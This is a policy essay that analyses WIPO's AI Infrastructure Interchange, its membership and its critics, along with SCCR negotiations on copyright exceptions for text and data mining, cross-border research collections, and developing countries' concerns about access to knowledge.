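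The framework commits WIPO to publishing the list of members, and a count of that list would be the fairest test of bias. McGlynn's (2026) blog post for one member company, *Voice-Swap joins WIPO's TEN alongside Google, Anthropic, UMG & more*, named eight others: Google, Anthropic, the internet company Cloudflare, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group and the music technology companies BMAT and Beatdapp. The network therefore includes both large AI developers and large rights holders. These nine members are only about a tenth of the network, though, and a company announcing its own membership would naturally mention the famous ones.

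WIPO named 16 speakers for the launch event, besides the two ministers and its own Director General. They included people from Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, Universal and the publishing group RELX. None came from a library, a university or a group that campaigns for access to knowledge. This limited evidence again suggests that the project favours organizations with something to sell or license more than it favours rights holders over AI companies.

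### The Centre's two criticisms

The Centre on Knowledge Governance's first criticism concerns the word "infrastructure". Its *WIPO Launches Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* points out that WIPO uses the word for tools that identify works and manage rights. Advocates of "public AI" use it for AI systems that are broadly accessible, democratically controlled and accountable to the communities they serve. WIPO's answers to common questions confirm the difference, stating that copyright infrastructure "is not about data centers or computing power".

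An intellectual property agency can reasonably leave computing power to others. The criticism is stronger where WIPO describes these tools as "developed by rightsholders and creators" to safeguard their rights, because identifiers could also help users find works that are out of copyright or free to use. The Centre doesn't reject the project, and it thinks the case for licensing and opt-outs is strongest for music and for imitations of voices and actors, where a model's output can compete with the works the model was trained on.

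Its second criticism is about timing, since AIII started before the Global Forum. *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* also asks how member states will oversee the technical work. WIPO replies that the network only discusses solutions and is not meant to design or build them. The network's decisions can't change the budget that states approve, and WIPO publishes the network's results. States can comment at an annual meeting, and WIPO has promised a separate group where government experts will exchange information. WIPO adds on the project's home page that the work will let states make more informed policy decisions.

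These safeguards let states comment on the project but give them little control over it. States don't choose the members or approve the topics, and the annual meeting lasts one day. WIPO's *AIII Annual Meeting* announced that the first meeting would be on 11 November 2026, the day after the Global Forum ended. WIPO had planned it for 2 October, so the change at least let states discuss policy before they heard about the tools. Hetzscholdt (2026) published an account of the day written by ChatGPT in *WIPO's AIII Meeting*. According to that account, the network had formed four focus groups and participants accepted that technology alone would not be enough. An AI-written summary is weak evidence of what people said, but the song's route into a training set leads to the same conclusion about technology.

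Authors and publishers welcomed AIII, and some want it to go further. The publishers' secretary general, José Borghino, told the launch meeting that AI companies owe rights holders "consent, credit and compensation". According to Barone's *IAF Intervention at WIPO's AIII Launch*, Kevin Fitzgerald of the International Authors Forum praised WIPO as a neutral convenor and called the technical focus a "very welcome first phase". He asked for a second phase on licensing models, "to start quite soon, please", and said Spain's culture minister had also called for a fair licensing infrastructure. Fitzgerald pointed out that WIPO has published non-binding models for licensing and legislation before. A model licence for training would be harder to present as neutral, because it would be most useful in countries where developers need permission to train.

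## What developing countries and legal scholars say about access, data and control

In February 2020, a group of copyright scholars asked WIPO for a new rule that would let researchers in different countries share collections of texts for text and data mining (Flynn, Geiger and colleagues, *Implementing User Rights for Research in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). KEI said in the same consultation that it was too early for new rules on AI, but the disagreement is limited because KEI mainly feared new exclusive rights and also wanted research protected.

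The scholars start from the principle that copyright covers an author's expression but not the facts and ideas in a work. Mining a work for those facts and ideas still involves copying it. Searching an existing database makes only temporary copies, which many countries already permit, but building the database requires lasting copies, and other researchers may need to copy it again to check the results. Flynn and colleagues argue that these copies do not harm authors, because nobody reads them instead of buying the original. One of their examples of mining is BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software detected the coronavirus outbreak by scanning 100,000 news reports a day in 65 languages.

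They call all this a "right to research" and derive it from freedom of information in human rights treaties. They prefer "right" to "exception" partly because it implies that users can enforce it against a contract or a digital lock.

Their claim that mining never replaces the original is much safer for research that extracts facts than for AI training in general. Software like BlueDot's searches news reports for signs of disease but doesn't write competing reports. Generative AI, which few people used in 2020, can produce songs that compete with the ones it was trained on, as CISAC complains.

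### How national laws differed

Some countries, such as the United States, rely on a general test of fairness that judges apply case by case. Others have written specific exceptions for mining. Flynn and colleagues compared the specific ones and found no common model in 2020:

| Question | What the laws provided |
| --- | --- |
| Which works may researchers mine? | Most laws covered every kind of work, but France's covered only scientific writings |
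| Which acts are allowed? | The EU exceptions covered copying, while Japan's also covered adapting a work |
| Must the researcher have lawful access to the works? | Yes in the EU directive and in British and French law; other laws didn't mention it |
| Can a contract forbid mining? | Not for EU research and heritage institutions, but owners could opt out of other mining |
| May researchers share the collection? | German law allowed it within a limited circle; no law expressly allowed sending it abroad |

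The scholars wanted WIPO to recommend the general fairness test because it can apply to any work, user or act. They also wanted it to warn countries against allowing exceptions only for non-commercial research, which could exclude projects that involve businesses. BlueDot is a private company, and HathiTrust, a collection of millions of digitized library books that researchers mine, grew out of a partnership between libraries and business. On access, contracts and digital locks, the scholars asked mainly for study and guidance.

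They do not mention that nobody knows for certain what a fairness test permits until a court has ruled. American universities can rely on two appeal court decisions about scanning whole books, but a university in a country with few copyright cases may prefer a narrow exception whose terms are set out in the law.

### Two researchers and one collection

Suppose a researcher at a university in Strasbourg copies 30,000 journal articles on coronaviruses to mine them. Her library subscribes to the journals, so the EU exception for research organizations lets her make the copies and keep them to check her results. A colleague in Chicago could probably build a similar collection under American fair use, but he would rather have hers so he can test whether her findings hold.

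A researcher who lawfully copies journal articles into a collection for text and data mining may still infringe copyright by sharing it with another researcher. Copyright owners have separate rights over copying a work and communicating it to others, and the EU exception for text and data mining covers only copying. Flynn and colleagues call the law on such sharing "unclear (at best)". The second researcher may be able to build his own collection lawfully, but his library may subscribe to different journals, in which case he wouldn't be testing the same material.

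A third colleague, in a country with no exception that covers mining, couldn't lawfully build a collection without the publishers' permission, and her own law might also stop her from copying one sent from abroad. An international rule would have to cover both sending and receiving collections.

WIPO solved a similar problem with the Marrakesh Treaty, which lets an organization that lawfully makes an accessible copy of a book for blind readers in one member country send it to a similar organization in another. In a shorter version of the article for the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Flynn, Geiger and Quintais (2020) proposed that the SCCR consider the same approach for research collections. The comparison is imperfect because an accessible book serves readers who couldn't use the ordinary edition, whereas a company could use 30,000 complete articles to train a commercial model. A treaty would have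 to specify who may receive a collection and what they may do with it.

WIPO's members have not adopted such a rule. The Secretariat's June 2026 report on the SCCR doesn't mention one, or any guidance on text and data mining. It lists the study of AI training and a new toolkit on access to library, archive and museum collections, but the committee's request for the study doesn't mention research. The researchers in Strasbourg and Chicago therefore still have no answer from WIPO, nearly seven years after the scholars asked for one.

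### The negotiations on limitations and exceptions

The SCCR could have taken up the proposal in its talks on limitations and exceptions. In 2012 the General Assembly told the committee to work towards "an appropriate international legal instrument or instruments" for libraries, archives, education, research and people with disabilities. Part of that work led to the Marrakesh Treaty, and states exchanged many draft texts on the rest until 2018. The committee then turned to conferences and information sessions, and WIPO suspended all rule-making during the Covid pandemic. A work programme adopted in March 2023 revived the subject.

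By December 2025 the committee had four texts before it. The African Group proposed a detailed draft with minimum standards and left its legal form open, listing a model law, a joint recommendation and a treaty as possibilities. The chair and vice-chair wrote a framework, and the United States submitted two statements of objectives and principles, one for libraries and archives and one for education and research.

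States set out their positions on whether an instrument should be binding at the Assemblies in July 2026, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO General Assembly Provides More Insight Into Way Forward on L&Es* (2026). The United States opposed any talks on a text if they were meant to lead to a binding instrument. The European Union also rejected a binding instrument, but it and the Central European and Baltic states were willing to reflect on non-binding ones. The Centre says Group B as a whole was also open to this, but the statement it quotes from Germany, speaking for Group B, supports only further discussion of a document by the chair.

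A joint recommendation seems the easiest compromise, since Brazil and the African Group have both said they are flexible about the form of the instrument. But a recommendation can't extend an exception that covers only copying, so it would help the Strasbourg researcher only if the EU then changed its own law. A treaty would oblige its members to make that change, but neither the EU nor the United States is likely to join, because both have opposed a treaty from the start.

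### What SCCR 48 agreed

Accounts of SCCR 48, in May 2026, differ on how far the committee got. The Centre's *Breakthrough at SCCR48* announced that "text-based negotiations" were about to start, and its July article called this a decision. Hackett (2026), of the library group EIFL, also reported a breakthrough in *Work on L&Es greenlighted at WIPO*, in which states gave the go-ahead for substantive work. According to WIPO's more reserved official summary, the chair will prepare "an informal document", drawing on the earlier texts, which the committee will use to look for common ground. The International Publishers Association described the document as a possible basis for "exchanges".

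Statements by the states that most wanted negotiations support the cautious version. Two months after the supposed decision, Iran said it hoped the next session would "open the door to genuine text-based negotiation". South Africa, which coordinates the African Group, complained of a lack of political will and proposed the group's own draft as the starting point. Neither would have needed to say this if member states had already agreed to negotiate. *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) also describes the session as a breakthrough, but it shares whole paragraphs with the Centre's article and so adds little independent support.

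Although the chair's draft is not binding, it is more than the committee had produced for several years. SCCR 49 was due to discuss it, but no account of the outcome was available by 5 December 2026.

For AI research, the topics of the chair's document matter as much as its status. The document is to cover preservation, education and people with disabilities that the Marrakesh Treaty doesn't cover. Research isn't on that list, although the agenda item includes research institutions. The chair and vice-chair's framework from SCCR 47, in the text WIPO published, did name cross-border matters for educational and research institutions as a priority. The new document may draw on that framework, but the committee could finish all three topics without helping the researchers in Strasbourg and Chicago.

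Allowing libraries to digitize old newspapers and recordings for preservation could indirectly give researchers more material in languages that today's AI models handle badly, but researchers would still need a right to mine it.

The broadcasting treaty could make access to data harder. Developers can use recorded broadcasts to build speech translation tools, and the current draft would give broadcasters rights over recordings of their signals and over stored programmes. The Centre warns that libraries and researchers might then need a broadcaster's permission to record something they had lawfully received. This is one reason critics want the treaty's exceptions to be mandatory. The African Group insists that the treaty and the work on exceptions advance together, which gives it leverage.

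### Unequal capacity and the Development Agenda

Developing countries' complaints about AI go beyond copyright exceptions. Iran and the least developed countries have raised concerns about unequal capacity to build and use AI, and GRULAC has asked for AI tools for patent and trademark offices. Brazil also cited the digital divide when it criticized the SCCR's agenda in May.

These complaints have a basis in WIPO's own Development Agenda, which commits it, among other things, to expanding its work on bridging the digital divide, discussing how to improve developing countries' access to knowledge and technology, and taking account of different levels of development when it makes rules. The Agenda doesn't require any particular rule on AI. Brazil counts limitations and exceptions as part of the Agenda, which is a fair reading of the Agenda's aims on access to knowledge, but other states can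 reasonably say that training programs and studies also carry it out.

WIPO has responded mostly with training and technical help. These suit GRULAC's request well, since an office with too few examiners can use search software whether or not states agree on copyright. They help much less when a university lacks computing power or the legal right to copy texts. Brazil made a similar point about the Secretariat's toolkits on exceptions, saying they may provide useful information but can't replace the instrument the Assembly asked for.

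Technical help can also involve choosing between policies. WIPO advises governments on their copyright laws, and Flynn, Geiger and Quintais wanted it to use that advice to promote broad exceptions for text and data mining. Publishers would presumably want WIPO to stress licensing. A government with few copyright specialists may rely heavily on WIPO's advice.

Ambassador Mzukisi Qobo, coordinator of the African Group, says developing countries often have the least permissive exceptions for the public interest. At a side event during SCCR 48, he added that when African countries try to match the United States or the European Union, others tell them they are undermining international norms. If he is right, part of the gap in AI capacity is legal, because a laboratory in Nairobi may need permission for work that one in Boston can do without it.

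His speech is good evidence of what the African Group wants and why. It can't show how many projects researchers have abandoned because of copyright, or whether they lacked money and computers more than legal permission. A group statement also tends to hide disagreement, because the coordinator reads out only what all the members could accept. The same limits apply to the European and American statements, which oppose a treaty but don't show that one would do harm.

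Some developing countries also object that WIPO's senior management includes too few people from their regions. This complaint is about WIPO in general and is not evidence about any decision on AI.

### Payment or access

Developing countries disagree about what the SCCR should do first. The African Group has focused mostly on exceptions. GRULAC has pressed for its work plan on the digital environment, which grew out of concern about musicians' pay, and Indonesia has proposed a treaty on royalties. According to the Wolters Kluwer article, Brazil and GRULAC have at times been less engaged in the work on exceptions. *Member States Debate Broadcasting Treaty, Limitations and Exceptions, and Digital Copyright*, written by Syam and Li for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, reports that Brazil had already complained about the balance of the agenda at SCCR 47.

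This is partly competition for time in a five-day meeting. Several members don't want the digital environment to become a standing item until the committee has finished its work on either broadcasting or exceptions. In principle, a country can support work on both exceptions and the digital environment, as Brazil does.

If a country gives performers a right to payment whenever a developer trains on their recordings, a university that builds a speech model may have to pay too. Exempting the university would deprive performers of that income. The usual compromise is to charge companies and let non-commercial researchers use the recordings for free. But Flynn and colleagues warned against this division, because companies do useful research and universities often sell the results of theirs. A country could instead exempt work that extracts facts and charge for models that produce competing songs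 or texts, though many models do both.

Publishers in developing countries also object to the broader exceptions WIPO is discussing. At a side event during SCCR 48, the International Publishers Association brought together publishers and authors from South Africa, Egypt and Brazil, who described how exposed local publishing is. A small publisher that depends on sales to schools, for instance, could lose much of its income if teachers were allowed to copy whole chapters, and the country might then have fewer books in its own languages.

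Supporters of exceptions have a good argument for text and data mining, since a researcher who counts words in a textbook doesn't give pupils a free copy. The same argument is weak for classroom copying, where the copy can replace a sale. For teaching, they have to rely on limits to how much a school may copy, or on payment for larger amounts.

Opponents of a treaty can also argue that it is legally unnecessary. The framework from SCCR 47 acknowledges that existing treaties let countries adopt exceptions suited to their own systems, so a government that wants a mining exception can pass one now, as Japan has. Qobo would reply that poorer countries meet resistance when they try. Even without that resistance, one country's exception can't authorize copying in another, so no country can settle the cross-border case alone.
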